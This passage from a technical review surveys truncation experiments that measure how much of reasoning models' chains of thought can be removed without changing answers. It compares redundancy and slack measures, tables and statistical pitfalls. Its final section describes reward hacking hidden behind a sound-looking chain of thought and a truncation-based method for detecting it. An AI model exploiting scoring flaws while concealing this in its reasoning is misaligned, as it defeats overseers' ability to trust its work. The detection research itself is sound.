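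An outside reader, a different model given the same prefix, helps separate the two. Zhai and colleagues repeated all their measurements with gpt-4o-mini, an OpenAI model that does not reason before answering. They told it to rely only on the reasoning provided, but their prompt also includes the problem and requires an answer, so the reader could solve an easy problem itself. The outside reader in *Reasoning Theater* is allowed to reply "N/A" if the prefix doesn't yet point to an answer, so it has less reason to fall back on its own knowledge.

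Huang and colleagues needed a more careful design because the answer in their experiment is a program. They cut short the chains of thought from four reasoning models and gave the prefixes to a single reader model, Qwen3-32B. They turned its reasoning mode off so that it could not replace the missing reasoning with its own. They scored each program by running tests on it.

Having a different model write the final answer can itself change the score. On BugsInPy, a collection of real bugs from open-source Python projects, 5.8% of the fixes written by R1-Distill-Llama-70B passed the tests. When a second model, the reader, wrote new fixes from the complete traces, 6.8% passed. Huang and colleagues therefore compare the reader's answers from truncated traces with its answers from complete ones, rather than with the original answers, so that they don't attribute the effect of changing models to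 truncation.

A milder version of the problem arises even when the model answers for itself. Lorup compared forced answers from Qwen3.5-9B with traces from the same model that ended naturally at matching lengths. Over 1,276 hard problems, three further sets of traces had 9, 17 and 32 more right answers than the comparison predicted. Some of the accuracy lost at a cut may be due to the interruption rather than the missing text.

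### Redundancy and slack

Recall that $k^*$ is the smallest number of steps after which the forced answer is correct. Zhai and colleagues define the redundancy of a trace with $N$ steps as

$$\rho = 1-\frac{k^*}{N}.$$

Lorup's measure is stricter. Let $a$ be the final answer of the trace itself, right or wrong. The answer is *fixed* at the first cut from which every forced answer, there and later, equals $a$:

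$$f=\min\{k : \pi(r_{1:j},x)=a \ \text{ for all } j \ge k\}, \qquad \text{slack}=1-\frac{f}{N}.$$

The formula counts steps to match the one above, whereas Lorup counts tokens.

The table gives the forced answer after each number of steps in two invented ten-step traces. Both traces are for a problem whose correct answer is 12.

| Steps kept | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 to 8 | 9 and 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
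| Trace P | 9 | 15 | 12 | 15 | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| Trace Q | 9 | 15 | 12 | 15 | 12 | 12 | 15 |

In trace P, the first correct answer comes after step 2, so redundancy is 80%. The answer then changes and doesn't become fixed until step 4, so slack is 60%. Stopping at step 2 would have given the correct answer, but stopping at step 3 would not. Redundancy of 80% therefore means only that one particular cut is safe, while slack of 60% means that every tested cut from step 4 onward gives the same answer.

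Trace Q ends with a wrong answer, so Zhai and colleagues would leave it out. Caldarella and colleagues would place its sufficient prefix at two steps and count the trace as harmful overthinking. Its slack is only 10%, since its final answer, 15, becomes fixed at step 9. *Stop When Reasoning Converges* (2026) instead measures the earliest step whose trial answer matches the final one, even if later trial answers differ. For trace Q that is step 1, so 90% of the trace would count as superfluous, although the forced answer was the correct 12 at six of the later cuts.

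If a trace ends in the correct answer, its slack cannot exceed its redundancy, provided both are measured with the same cuts. Published figures for slack and redundancy also use different averaging methods. Zhai and colleagues average the percentages of individual traces, so each trace counts equally, while Lorup pools all the tokens, so long traces count for more. For a 100-token trace with 90% slack and a 10,000-token trace with 10% slack, the first method gives 50% and the second 11%.

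The number of steps in a trace also limits how much redundancy can be measured. Zhai and colleagues start at $k=1$, so redundancy can never exceed $1-1/N$, which is 80% for a trace of five steps and 98% for one of fifty. This ceiling means that the absolute length of a trace partly confounds the ratio, although they argue that it does not. Their 7-billion-parameter model averaged only 5.5 steps on GSM8K, so the ceiling explains at least part of its comparatively low redundancy there.

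Changing the 12-word minimum in the rule for dividing traces to 6, 18 or 24 words moved DeepSeek-R1's redundancy on MATH-500 by less than one point. This check left the splits at blank lines and opening words unchanged. All four estimates are close to 76%, but the main result for the same model and test is 69.0%, so the check apparently used a different version of the measurement.

The 2,048-token grid can place the point where an answer becomes fixed either too late or too early. Lorup calls the grid conservative because an answer may become fixed well before the next cut reveals it. But a model could also switch to another answer and back between two cuts, and the grid would then place the fixed point too early. The grid can only overestimate $k^*$, because skipping cuts can make the first correct answer appear later but never earlier.

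### Which traces count, and whether zero is a cut

Zhai and colleagues kept only the traces that ended in a correct answer, 1,880 of 2,520, to measure how much of a successful attempt was necessary. This excludes every trace that reached the right answer but ended with a wrong one. It also removes more of the hard problems, so a figure for the hardest level describes only the problems the model solved. Lorup's measure also covers traces that end in a wrong answer, where slack is reasoning that left the wrong answer unchanged. Cutting that reasoning saves tokens without lowering accuracy, but the shorter prefix isn't sufficient in the usual sense because it still leads to a wrong answer.

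The meaning of results from the shortest prefixes depends on whether the experimenter also tests the empty prefix. If the forced answer is correct after one step, that step may have contained the key idea, or the model may have been able to answer correctly before it wrote anything. Without a forced answer at zero steps, the two cases look the same. *The Last Word Often Wins* (2026) lacks this comparison in its "early commitment ratio", the share of eventually correct traces whose forced answer is already correct after the first step. A high ratio is therefore ambiguous, though a low one still shows that the answer was not available early.

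| Study | Cuts | Who answers | Compared with | Traces counted | Empty prefix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lanham and colleagues | Every sentence | Same model | Final answer of the trace | All | Yes |
| Zhai and colleagues | Every step, or about 30 cuts | Same model, then gpt-4o-mini | Right answer | Those that end right | No |
| Caldarella and colleagues | Every line break | Same model | Right answer | All | Yes |
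| Lorup | Every 2,048 tokens | Same model | Final answer of the trace | All | No |
| Huang and colleagues | 25%, 50%, 75% | Qwen3-32B, reasoning off | Software tests | All | No |
| Jiang and colleagues | High-entropy points | Same model | Right answer | All | No |

Some experiments remove parts of a trace other than the end. Zhai and colleagues also delete one step at a time, keeping the rest. This tests whether a particular step is necessary, which it usually won't be if a later step repeats its result. They also keep only the last, the middle or a random part of the trace. The last part often states the answer, so success there may show only that the model can copy. Prefixes mostly avoid this problem, because a prefix that ends before the model has written its result contains no answer to copy.

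### How "first correct" rewards lucky guesses

Looking for the first correct forced answer gives the model many attempts and stops at the first success. If each of $n$ forced answers were an independent guess that is right with probability $p$, the chance of at least one success would be

$$1-(1-p)^n.$$

A model that knew nothing and guessed independently among four options at each of ten cuts would give the right answer at least once in $1-0.75^{10}$, or 94%, of traces. If the first correct answer is taken as the point where the model "reached" the solution, all the text after it would count as overthinking.

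Real forced answers are far from independent. Neighbouring prefixes share nearly all their text, and a model that gives the same wrong answer at all ten cuts has made only one guess. The 94% is therefore best read as the high end of what pure guessing could achieve. However, an experiment can use many more than ten cuts. In the experiments of Caldarella and colleagues, Qwen3's traces averaged about 126 steps on GPQA, a set of four-option, graduate-level science questions.

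The bias is most serious when a study reports the accuracy a model would have if it always stopped at its first correct answer. That figure resembles *pass@k*, the share of problems on which at least one of $k$ attempts is right, while ordinary accuracy allows a single attempt. Caldarella and colleagues plot the two side by side. Cutting every trace at a preset point and reporting the accuracy there avoids this selection, so guessing adds the same 25% it adds to any four-option test.

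Caldarella and colleagues argue that luck cannot explain their results, because if early right answers were mostly random, they should come and go at least as often in multiple-choice questions as in free-form ones. They found the opposite, with harmful overthinking in 24% of free-form cases and 11% of multiple-choice ones. This is decent evidence against pure guessing, but the two kinds of question also differ in how many places a trace can be cut. In their text-only tests, Qwen3 wrote about 373 steps per trace on free-form AIME problems, three times as many as on the multiple-choice GPQA.

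In the data of Zhai and colleagues, many traces give the right answer at the very first cut. Lucky guesses adding up over repeated attempts cannot explain these, because the model had only one attempt. For these traces, the larger weakness is that the experiment did not test an empty prefix, in which the model answers with no reasoning.

Requiring the answer to stay the same at every later cut filters out most chance matches. Five independent guesses among four options would all match a given answer about once in a thousand times. But the filter fails if a model guesses at the start and repeats that guess to the end, because its answer then counts as fixed from the first cut and all the reasoning after that counts as unnecessary.

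## How much of a trace can be removed

Estimates of how much of a reasoning trace can be removed range from about a quarter to more than nine tenths. The highest figures come from experiments that search for the earliest stopping point in each trace. Experiments that remove the same share of every trace and count the resulting errors usually support smaller cuts.

### The first correct answer

Zhai and colleagues sampled three traces per problem from each of four models, on 60 GSM8K problems and 150 MATH-500 problems. In the 1,880 traces that ended with a correct answer, they measured redundancy, the share of steps that come after the sufficient prefix.

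| Model | Test | Correct traces | Mean steps per trace | Median sufficient prefix (steps) | Redundancy (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | GSM8K | 163 | 12.0 | 1 | 77.8% (75.4–79.9) |
| DeepSeek-R1 | MATH-500 | 347 | 21.3 | 2 | 69.0% (66.9–71.1) |
| QwQ-32B | GSM8K | 172 | 23.0 | 1 | 92.5% (91.8–93.2) |
| QwQ-32B | MATH-500 | 332 | 46.1 | 1 | 91.0% (89.6–92.3) |
| R1-Distill-7B | GSM8K | 120 | 5.5 | 1 | 67.5% (64.3–70.4) |
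| R1-Distill-7B | MATH-500 | 261 | 32.4 | 5 | 61.3% (58.0–64.5) |
| Qwen3-30B-Thinking | GSM8K | 171 | 16.4 | 1 | 90.6% (89.8–91.2) |
| Qwen3-30B-Thinking | MATH-500 | 314 | 61.6 | 1 | 90.9% (89.1–92.5) |

The median sufficient prefix is a single step in six of the eight rows. On GSM8K, the mean is 1.2 steps for QwQ and 1.1 for Qwen3, close to the minimum of one step, since empty prefixes were not tested. The GSM8K percentages for these two models therefore mostly reflect how much they wrote after the first step. When gpt-4o-mini read the prefixes instead, it needed more of the trace in all eight cases.

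On MATH-500, the median sufficient prefix is one step for both QwQ and Qwen3, but the means are 7.2 and 9.1 steps because some traces needed far more. In DeepSeek-R1's trace for a problem about the domain of log x², the first of 86 steps was sufficient. The other 85 steps reach the same result in many different ways and consider, among other things, whether "log" means the natural logarithm. In a problem on converting between number bases, the same model made one substitution after another, and the correct answer was not available until the last of 45 steps.

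A third problem, about seating people in a circle, is harder to classify. The first of 141 steps was enough to get the correct answer, but that step only set up the calculation, so the answer must have come at least partly from outside the text.

Redundancy is nearly the same whether measured in steps or words, differing by at most five points in any row. It also varies little between successful attempts at the same MATH-500 problem, with an average standard deviation of about 3 points for QwQ and 11 for R1-Distill-7B. A single trace therefore gives a fair estimate of how redundant a model's reasoning is on a given problem, provided the model solves it.

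### The answer that stays

A model can reach a correct answer, change it, and later return to it. *Settle* (Brown, Fu and Russell, 2026) gives an example from a Qwen3-4B trace on a problem about an angle in a pie chart. After 1,235 tokens, the forced answer is the correct 107 degrees. It later changes to 106, and from token 1,573 onward it is always 107. The sufficient prefix is 1,235 tokens long, but the answer is not fixed until 338 tokens later. *TRACES* (2026) also reports that models still switch answers after their first correct one, though less often.

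Brown and colleagues cut 500 Qwen3-4B traces on MATH-500 at up to 40 points each and forced an answer at each cut. In 87.8% of the traces, a correct answer appeared before the end and stayed correct at every later cut. The median trace in this group reached that point after 21.1% of its length.

Lorup measured slack, which also includes text written after a wrong answer has stopped changing. The measurement used one Qwen3.5-9B trace for each of 3,551 problems, with a thinking budget of 32K tokens and a forced answer every 2,048 tokens. The hard set has 1,276 of these problems: 279 from recent mathematics competitions, 397 hard problems from MATH and 600 graduate-level questions from SuperGPQA. The confirmation set has the other 2,275, which cover mathematics, science, logic, general knowledge and code, and the model gets more of them right.

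| Problems | Mean thinking tokens | Before the answer is fixed | After it is fixed | Slack (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard set | 16,057 | 7,379 | 8,677 | 54.0% (51.9–56.2) |
| Confirmation set | 10,729 | 3,880 | 6,849 | 63.8% (62.4–65.2) |

In half of all the traces, the answer was fixed within the first 36% of the thinking. Lorup treats the 402 traces that were too short to test as having no slack. In about 95% of the rest, the answer was fixed before the end.

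Wrong answers become fixed almost as early as right ones. On both sets, 59% of the tokens were slack in traces that ended in a wrong answer, compared with 65% and 67% in traces that ended in a right one. So an answer that has stopped changing is only weak evidence that the model has solved the problem.

Someone reading the traces would miss most of this excess. Lorup also searched them for statements such as "the answer is", and found the first one after which every such statement agreed with the final answer. Only 8% of the tokens on the hard set and 10% on the confirmation set came after that statement. The model could usually give its final answer long before it stated that answer as a conclusion. Chen and colleagues' 2024 efficiency score also relied on written answers, so it probably understated the excess too.

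Earlier measurements with forced answers also gave lower figures. *Answer Convergence as a Signal for Early Stopping in Reasoning* (Liu and Wang, 2025) cut traces from R1-Distill-Qwen-32B after every sentence and looked for the point after which the answer no longer changed. In mathematics, this point typically came after about 60% of the steps, so the remaining 40% could be removed without changing the answer. The most common values were later, at around 80% of the trace for GSM8K and MATH-500 and 90% for GPQA and AIME 2024. NaturalQuestions, a set of factual questions, was the only dataset where the answer was usually fixed almost from the start.

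Part of the increase since then may come from the models. R1-Distill-Qwen-32B wrote about 1,960 tokens per MATH-500 problem in Liu and Wang's tests, while Qwen3-4B wrote about 4,830 in Brown and colleagues' tests. The spacing of the cuts also matters, because cutting after every sentence creates many more chances for a stray answer, and one near the end moves the fixed point past it. Nobody has run both spacings on the same traces, so it is hard to tell how much of the increase is real.

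### The same cut for every trace

A more direct test is to remove a comparable part of every trace and see how many answers go wrong. Jiang and colleagues did this with R1-Distill-Qwen-7B on MATH-500, dividing each trace into segments at points of high uncertainty. Dropping the last segment removed 26.8% of the reasoning tokens and lowered accuracy from 92.8% to 92.6%. Dropping the last four removed 67.4% of the tokens and lowered accuracy by 8.6 points.

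The paper reports no confidence intervals, but on 500 problems a loss of 0.2 points is one problem, which could easily be chance. A loss of 8.6 points is 43 problems, which almost certainly is not. The paper also mentions no limit on the answer's length, so the model could have done some of the removed reasoning there.

Huang and colleagues tested programming problems from HumanEval Pro (164 tasks) and MBPP Pro (374 tasks). Each task requires writing a function and then a harder one that uses it. Qwen3-32B wrote three programs from each shortened trace of the four reasoning models. Keeping only the first half of each trace lowered accuracy most for QwQ-32B on HumanEval Pro, from 79.3% to 76.2%. For R1-Distill-Qwen-32B on the same test, accuracy rose from 78.7% to 79.1%. None of the differences was statistically significant.

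That is weaker evidence than it sounds. The significance test uses only the tasks whose outcome changed between the full and the shortened trace. If $n$ tasks changed and every one of them went from right to wrong, the p-value is $2\times(1/2)^n$. Huang and colleagues ran 180 such tests and corrected for the number, so the strongest result had to satisfy

$$2\times\left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^{n} < \frac{0.05}{180},$$

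which requires $n \ge 13$. Thirteen tasks are 8% of HumanEval Pro, so a loss of less than eight points in a single run could never have been significant there. On MBPP Pro the minimum is 3.5 points.

When half of each trace was removed, accuracy fell in seven of the eight combinations of model and test, which suggests a small but real loss. The average loss over the four models was 1.7 points on HumanEval Pro and 1.1 on MBPP Pro. When only the first quarter was kept, the average loss was over 4 points on HumanEval Pro and 1.4 on MBPP Pro.

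These losses should also be compared with the gain from reasoning. In separate runs with no reasoning, Qwen3-32B scored 71.1% on HumanEval Pro and 68.1% on MBPP Pro. With its own full traces as input, it scored 76.8% and 70.1%. The full trace therefore added about six points on the first test and two on the second, so cutting it could not have lowered the scores by much more than that. On HumanEval Pro, the model scored 74.2% with the first half of the trace and 72.0% with the first quarter. Removing half the text lowered the score by only 2.6 points, but that was nearly half of the benefit.

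Truncation lowers the same model's accuracy far more on problems that it can rarely solve without reasoning. *Ceiling of a Task* (2026) reports that Qwen3-32B's accuracy on AIME 2024 was 60.0% with the first three quarters of each trace, 33.3% with the first half and 13.3% with the first quarter. These figures are close to the shares of problems whose answer appeared in the remaining text, which were 68.3%, 38.3% and 15.8%. The model seldom gave the right answer unless it had already written that answer in the part of the trace that was kept.

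### Why the estimates differ

The table lists the 2026 results. The first four rows give the share of the trace that comes after some stopping point, and the other rows give the accuracy kept or lost after a cut.

| Study | Model and problems | Traces counted | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhai and colleagues | Four models, GSM8K and MATH-500 | 1,880, all ending right | Share of steps after the first correct forced answer | 61–93% |
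| Brown and colleagues | Qwen3-4B, MATH-500 | The 87.8% of 500 with a lasting correct answer before the end | Share of length after the correct answer stops changing | 79% (median) |
| Lorup | Qwen3.5-9B, hard set | All 1,276 | Share of tokens after the final answer is fixed | 54% (52–56) |
| Lorup | Qwen3.5-9B, confirmation set | All 2,275 | Share of tokens after the final answer is fixed | 64% (62–65) |
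| Jiang and colleagues | R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, MATH-500 | All | Accuracy lost when the last segments go | 0.2 points for 26.8% of tokens; 8.6 points for 67.4% |
| Huang and colleagues | Four models, HumanEval Pro and MBPP Pro | All | Accuracy lost when the second half goes | At most 3.1 points, none significant |
| *Ceiling of a Task* | Qwen3-32B, AIME 2024 | All | Accuracy with part of the trace kept | 60.0% with three quarters; 33.3% with half |

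*Constructing Pareto Frontiers of Optimal Reasoning Termination Methods for Overthinking* (2026) measures the share of thinking that comes after the point of highest measured accuracy. Averaged over tests in mathematics, science and programming, this share ranges from 41.1% to 74.4% across six models. Picking the highest point on a noisy curve favours points that were high by chance, so stopping there probably improves accuracy less than the measurements suggest.

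Even on the same test, less of a trace appears removable when the correct answer has to last. In more than 70% of Qwen3-30B-Thinking's correct MATH-500 traces, the first correct answer came within the first tenth. For Qwen3-4B, the median point at which a correct answer stopped changing was 21% of the way through the trace. The models differ in size and the cuts differ in spacing, so the gap is only a rough guide to how often early correct answers later change.

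The choice of traces matters at least as much. Among traces that finished with a right answer, Lorup's slack is 65% on the hard set and 67% on the confirmation set. Across all traces, the two sets differ by ten points, mostly because of traces that ran into the 32K limit. The hard set had 213 of these, a sixth of the traces but about a third of all the tokens, and only 36% of their thinking was slack. Zhai and colleagues measured only successful traces, so their result leaves out all such cases.

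It can also leave out problems that the model can solve. In the Zhai study, R1-Distill-7B ended with a correct answer in only 261 of 450 MATH-500 traces (58%), while Jiang and colleagues report 92.8% for the same model on the full test. The Zhai study's limit of 8,192 tokens may explain part of the difference. The missing traces are probably longer than average and come from harder problems. Zhai and colleagues found that redundancy falls with difficulty for every model, so an estimate that included the missing traces would likely be below 61%.

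Averages can also hide the harder cases by weighting short and long traces equally, as Zhai and colleagues do. Dividing the mean sufficient prefix by the mean number of steps gives long traces more weight, as Lorup's method does. On MATH-500, this lowers the redundancy estimate from 91% to 84% for QwQ, from 91% to 85% for Qwen3 and from 69% to 64% for DeepSeek-R1. The longest traces have a smaller removable share, and they use most of the compute.

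The remaining difference is whether the cuts were fitted to each trace. For R1-Distill-7B on MATH-500, an average of 61.3% of the steps in a successful trace could be removed without losing accuracy, provided each cut fell exactly at the first correct answer. When Jiang and colleagues removed a similar share from all traces without consulting the answers, accuracy fell by 8.6 points. Lorup's figures also depend on cuts fitted to each trace. Stopping every trace where its answer became fixed would have reduced total output to 44% of its length on the hard set and 35% on the confirmation set without changing any answers, but those points can be identified only from the finished trace. Simple rules for finding them in advance reduce accuracy. *CALM* (2026) reports a loss of 10.4 points on OlympiadBench from stopping at the first repeated answer.

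A flat thinking budget requires no knowledge of the trace, but it misses much of the potential saving. Brown and colleagues capped Qwen3-4B at 4,096 tokens on MATH-500 and forced an answer from any trace that was still running. Average output fell by 35%, from 4,829 tokens to 3,115, but accuracy fell from 95.2% to 87.7%. In Lorup's experiment, halving the budget from 32K to 16K lowered accuracy by 1.1 points on the confirmation set and 5.6 on the hard set. A flat budget removes no unnecessary tokens from short traces and cuts only the long ones, where the model is more likely to still be working out the answer.

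## What the removed text was doing

High redundancy can mean that the opening steps contained the solution, or that the model could answer before it wrote anything.

### Answers without any reasoning

The *no-reasoning baseline* helps distinguish these cases. It is a model's accuracy when it must answer without a chain of thought, which is the same as forcing an answer after an empty prefix. Zhai and colleagues did not report it, but Caldarella and colleagues reported it for two text-only models and five that also take images as input, including R1-VL in the table. AI2D contains questions about diagrams, and MathVerse contains math problems with figures.

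| Model | Test | No reasoning | Full trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 | GPQA | 37.0% | 55.8% |
| Qwen3 | AIME 2025 | 25.0% | 58.3% |
| InternS1 | GPQA | 37.3% | 64.4% |
| InternS1 | AIME 2025 | 11.1% | 38.9% |
| R1-VL | AI2D | 79.6% | 80.3% |
| R1-VL | MathVerse | 26.2% | 52.8% |

On AI2D, none of the five image models gains more than 1.2 points from reasoning, so nearly all of their reasoning there is unnecessary, including the part a truncation experiment would keep. On MathVerse, however, reasoning doubles R1-VL's accuracy.

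Random guessing would score 25% on GPQA, so 37.0% is modest. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so guesses almost never succeed. When Qwen3 gets one right with no written reasoning, it has either worked out the answer internally or memorized it from a published problem. The AIME figures are rough, though. Qwen3's are all multiples of 1/12 and InternS1's are all multiples of 1/18, so they may rest on as few as 12 attempts for Qwen3 and 18 for InternS1.

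The idea that reasoning models can work without explicit reasoning goes back at least to *Reasoning Models Can Be Effective Without Thinking* (Ma, He and colleagues, 2025). According to *Revisiting Complete Reasoning Traces for Post-Training* (Hwang, Yun and colleagues, 2026), that paper showed that models can solve some problems efficiently this way, though sometimes less accurately.

A baseline matters because average redundancy mixes two kinds of trace. Let $s$ be the share of successful traces on problems the model could have answered unaided, $\rho_0$ the average redundancy of those traces, and $\rho_1$ the average for the others. Then

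$$\rho = s\,\rho_0 + (1-s)\,\rho_1.$$

Suppose a model shows 80% redundancy overall, could have answered 60% of the problems without a chain of thought, and shows 98% redundancy on those. On the problems where it needed to reason, redundancy is only 53%. Zhai and colleagues' results cannot be split this way without a baseline. GSM8K problems are easy for current models, so $s$, the share they could answer without a chain of thought, could well be large.

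### The same prefix, another reader

As a different check, Zhai and colleagues had gpt-4o-mini answer from the same prefixes. If a prefix contains the solution, any competent model should answer about equally well from it.

| Model that wrote the trace | GSM8K: own answers | GSM8K: gpt-4o-mini | MATH-500: own answers | MATH-500: gpt-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 77.8% | 58.1% | 69.0% | 58.2% |
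| QwQ-32B | 92.5% | 59.7% | 91.0% | 60.2% |
| R1-Distill-7B | 67.5% | 34.1% | 61.3% | 52.0% |
| Qwen3-30B-Thinking | 90.6% | 33.5% | 90.9% | 31.0% |

Qwen3 has the largest drops, such as from 90.6% to 33.5% on GSM8K. Zhai and colleagues attribute Qwen3's gap to "stylistic affinity", meaning the model is good at extracting an answer from text in its own style.

Familiarity with the style can't be the whole explanation, because the prefix often doesn't contain the answer yet. On GSM8K, Qwen3's sufficient prefix averages 1.1 steps, and an opening step often does little more than restate the problem or set up the calculation. It seems more likely that Qwen3 often does the remaining arithmetic itself while producing the forced answer. Zhai and colleagues also told only gpt-4o-mini to rely on the reasoning provided, so some gap would probably appear even between two equally able models.

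But how a trace is written also seems to matter. On MATH-500, gpt-4o-mini needed about 40% of the steps in QwQ's traces and 69% of those in Qwen3's. The model reading the traces and the problems were the same, so most of this difference presumably comes from the traces themselves.

Results were mixed when sufficient prefixes were compared trace by trace. DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-4o-mini had the same sufficient prefix in 28.4% of MATH-500 traces, and gpt-4o-mini needed 1.9 fewer steps than DeepSeek-R1 on average. Qwen3 and gpt-4o-mini never had the same sufficient prefix, and Qwen3 needed 28 fewer steps than gpt-4o-mini, but that comparison covers only 48 of Qwen3's 314 correct traces.

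Forcing both models to answer from an empty prefix would largely settle the question. If Qwen3 does as well with no steps as with one, the first step contributed nothing. Until someone runs that test, the gpt-4o-mini figures are the better estimate of how much text follows a written-out solution, though they may be too high for problems that gpt-4o-mini can solve by itself.

### Deleting steps and keeping fragments

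Zhai and colleagues deleted single steps from complete traces and called a step critical if removing it changed the forced answer. They noted in the prompt that a step was missing. On MATH-500, 80 of 8,507 steps (0.9%) were critical, and on GSM8K, 125 of 3,042 (4.1%) were.

Removing a single step therefore usually doesn't matter, as expected when later steps repeat earlier results. A complete trace also tends to state its answer more than once, and a model forced to answer can copy any of those statements.

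Deleting a step apparently does more than remove information. Qwen3 had the highest share of critical steps on GSM8K, 8.9%, or about one and a half per trace of average length. Yet in the truncation test it could usually answer from the opening step alone, so deleting one step out of sixteen should rarely remove information it needed. The break in the text, or the note about it, may have disrupted some of the answers.

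In another test, Zhai and colleagues took 120 correct MATH-500 traces per model and kept only the first, middle, last or a random part of each, comparing parts of equal length. The last 5% of QwQ's traces was enough for a correct answer every time. For DeepSeek-R1, the last part was enough at least 96% of the time at every length. The first part had to include half the trace before accuracy reached 75–85%. A judge model, apparently gpt-4o-mini again, gave these answers.

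The opening halves are more informative because the endings usually state the answer. All of these traces ended with the correct answer, but the judge missed it in 15–25% of cases when given only the first half.

Hwang and colleagues instead cut pieces out of the beginning, middle or end and kept everything else. They used S1.1-32B, a later version of the s1 model, on 100 GPQA problems. The model wrote a new answer from each damaged trace, and they compared its text with the answer from the full trace. One of their measures was the Jaccard similarity,

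$$J(A,B)=\frac{|A\cap B|}{|A\cup B|},$$

the share of all the distinct words in answers $A$ and $B$ that appear in both. The other, ROUGE-L, is based on the longest sequence of words that the two answers have in common. For every length of cut, the answers stayed most similar when the missing piece came from the middle.

Neither measure checks whether the answer is right. If a model gives the same explanation but chooses option C instead of B, the similarity is almost perfect, while a correct answer worded differently scores poorly. Much of an answer's wording may also come from the end of the trace. The experiment is therefore better evidence of where the answer gets its wording than of which reasoning it depends on.

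Hwang and colleagues also replaced segments with text that a pretrained model generated, and measured how strongly the model still expected the original answer. They used perplexity,

$$\text{PPL}=\exp\!\left(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log p_i\right),$$

where $p_i$ is the probability the model gives to the $i$-th of the answer's $n$ tokens. Lower values mean that the model finds the answer more predictable. Perplexity was 1.54 with the original trace, 1.52 with the middle replaced, 1.56 with the beginning replaced and 1.58 with the end replaced. The order agrees with the first test, but the effect is tiny. In terms of the typical probability per token, the range is from 63% to 66%.

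### What the late steps contain

Hwang and colleagues looked at what kind of text a model writes at each stage, which deletion tests don't show. They took 30 traces with more than 300 steps from each of s1K-1.1 and OpenThoughts3, two collections of reasoning traces for training other models. From each trace they picked the first 12 steps, the last 12 and 12 at random from the middle. Three language models labelled the function of each step, and a label counted if at least two agreed. The table gives percentages of steps, leaving out those without agreement.

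| Collection | Region | Planning | Deduction | Verification | Backtracking | Reformulation | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| s1K-1.1 | Early | 33 | 44 | 2 | 5 | 14 | 0 |
| s1K-1.1 | Middle | 11 | 54 | 9 | 14 | 7 | 2 |
| s1K-1.1 | Late | 6 | 31 | 12 | 13 | 5 | 30 |
| OpenThoughts3 | Early | 49 | 23 | 2 | 9 | 13 | 0 |
| OpenThoughts3 | Middle | 26 | 39 | 7 | 13 | 8 | 1 |
| OpenThoughts3 | Late | 10 | 29 | 13 | 8 | 7 | 28 |

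Verification and backtracking together account for 20–25% of both middle and late steps in these traces, less checking than the word "overthinking" might suggest. Deduction is the most common activity in the middle steps and still makes up about three in ten of the last twelve.

Hwang and colleagues read the mixture of deduction and backtracking in the middle of the trace as a sign that the model tries many approaches and later drops them. They add that the labels do not show whether a step is redundant. An abandoned attempt may still have helped by ruling out an approach. The labels also follow position in the trace and do not identify where the sufficient prefix ends.

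The large share of late deduction fits an odd result in Lorup's data. Across Qwen3.5-9B and Concise-9B, the version Lorup trained to write less, slack makes up only 5% to 11% of the thinking tokens when measured by explicit statements such as "the answer is", but 41% to 64% when measured by forced answers.

One reason is that only 50% of Qwen3.5-9B's traces on the hard set contain such a statement before the end, with all later statements agreeing with it. The other traces add nothing to the total. The statement also comes late in the traces that have one. If traces with and without it are about equally long, roughly 16% of the tokens in the traces with it come after it, still far below 54%.

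On the hard set, 95% of the answers forced after the model states an answer match its final answer, as do 76% of those forced before the statement. Some of the text before the statement therefore derives an answer the model could already guess, and some of it tests an answer the model already has.

### Checks that change nothing

Text that isn't needed to reach an answer can still be useful for checking it. If a check finds no mistake, removing it doesn't change the answer, so it looks redundant in a truncation experiment. But checking is useful in the traces where it does find a mistake.

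Suppose a model answers 100 questions and gets 90 right at first. It then checks every answer, corrects five of the ten wrong ones and spoils none of the right ones. Checking halves the number of errors, but it changes nothing in 90 of the 95 traces that end correctly. A study that keeps only correct traces, as Zhai and colleagues' does, would find the check superfluous in almost all of them.

In *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026) deliberately inserted mistakes into models' reasoning to see how the models would respond. They took 600 competition problems that all nine of their open reasoning models could solve, and cut each model's trace at five points between 10% and 90% of its length. At each cut they added or altered a step, then had the model generate eight continuations from that point. Some changes were errors,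 such as a false mathematical fact, and others were noise, such as a paragraph from Wikipedia.

The models usually recovered, with at least five of the eight continuations reaching the right answer. In one example, the inserted text gave a false rule about multiplying by 9, and the model continued with "Wait, no, that's not quite right". About 15% of sentences in these traces normally express doubt. That share jumped right after an intervention and returned to normal within about five sentences. The share was slightly higher in traces that later succeeded.

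Another intervention had a different model reword the trace up to the cut while keeping its content. This removed much of the hedging, as doubt fell to 6.8% of sentences in the reworded part and stayed low, at 7.6%, in what the original model wrote next. The change seemed harmless, but it lowered accuracy more consistently than any of the other six interventions. It also shortened the reasoning by 22% to 62% in seven of the nine models, but more than tripled its length in the other two.

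This suggests that expressions of doubt are useful, but rewriting may also have removed small details, although a manual comparison of 100 rewritten traces was meant to guard against that. Adding only the word "Wait" after the intervention is a cleaner test. On logic problems, with the cut at 10% of the trace, this raised the share of problems with at least five right continuations by 3.0 percentage points when the intervention was rewriting, and by 20.5 points when it was the start of an unrelated chain of thought. After a wrong step the gain was only 0.9 points, so the models hardly needed the added word to detect an obvious error.

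Models may catch inserted errors more easily than their own. When Qwen3.5-9B finished with a wrong answer in Lorup's tests, most of the thinking came after the model had settled on that answer, and any checking in it did not correct the mistake. Von Recum and colleagues' experiments show that models can use doubt to recover, but not how often the doubt in an ordinary trace is useful enough to justify its length.

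### When an early answer signals a shortcut

People also use reasoning text to check whether a model reached its answer honestly. *Reward hacking* means earning a high score in training by exploiting a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the task. A model can reward hack while writing a chain of thought that looks sound, which leaves readers of the text with little evidence of the hacking.

Wang, Joshi and colleagues (2025), in *Is It Thinking or Cheating?*, use truncation to catch such cases. A shortcut normally takes less effort than the real task, so a model that uses one should be able to earn the reward after very little of its reasoning. They cut each trace at several fractions $f$ of its length, force answers and average the reward $\bar R(f)$. The score is the area under that curve,

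$$\text{TRACE}=\int_0^1 \bar R(f)\,df.$$

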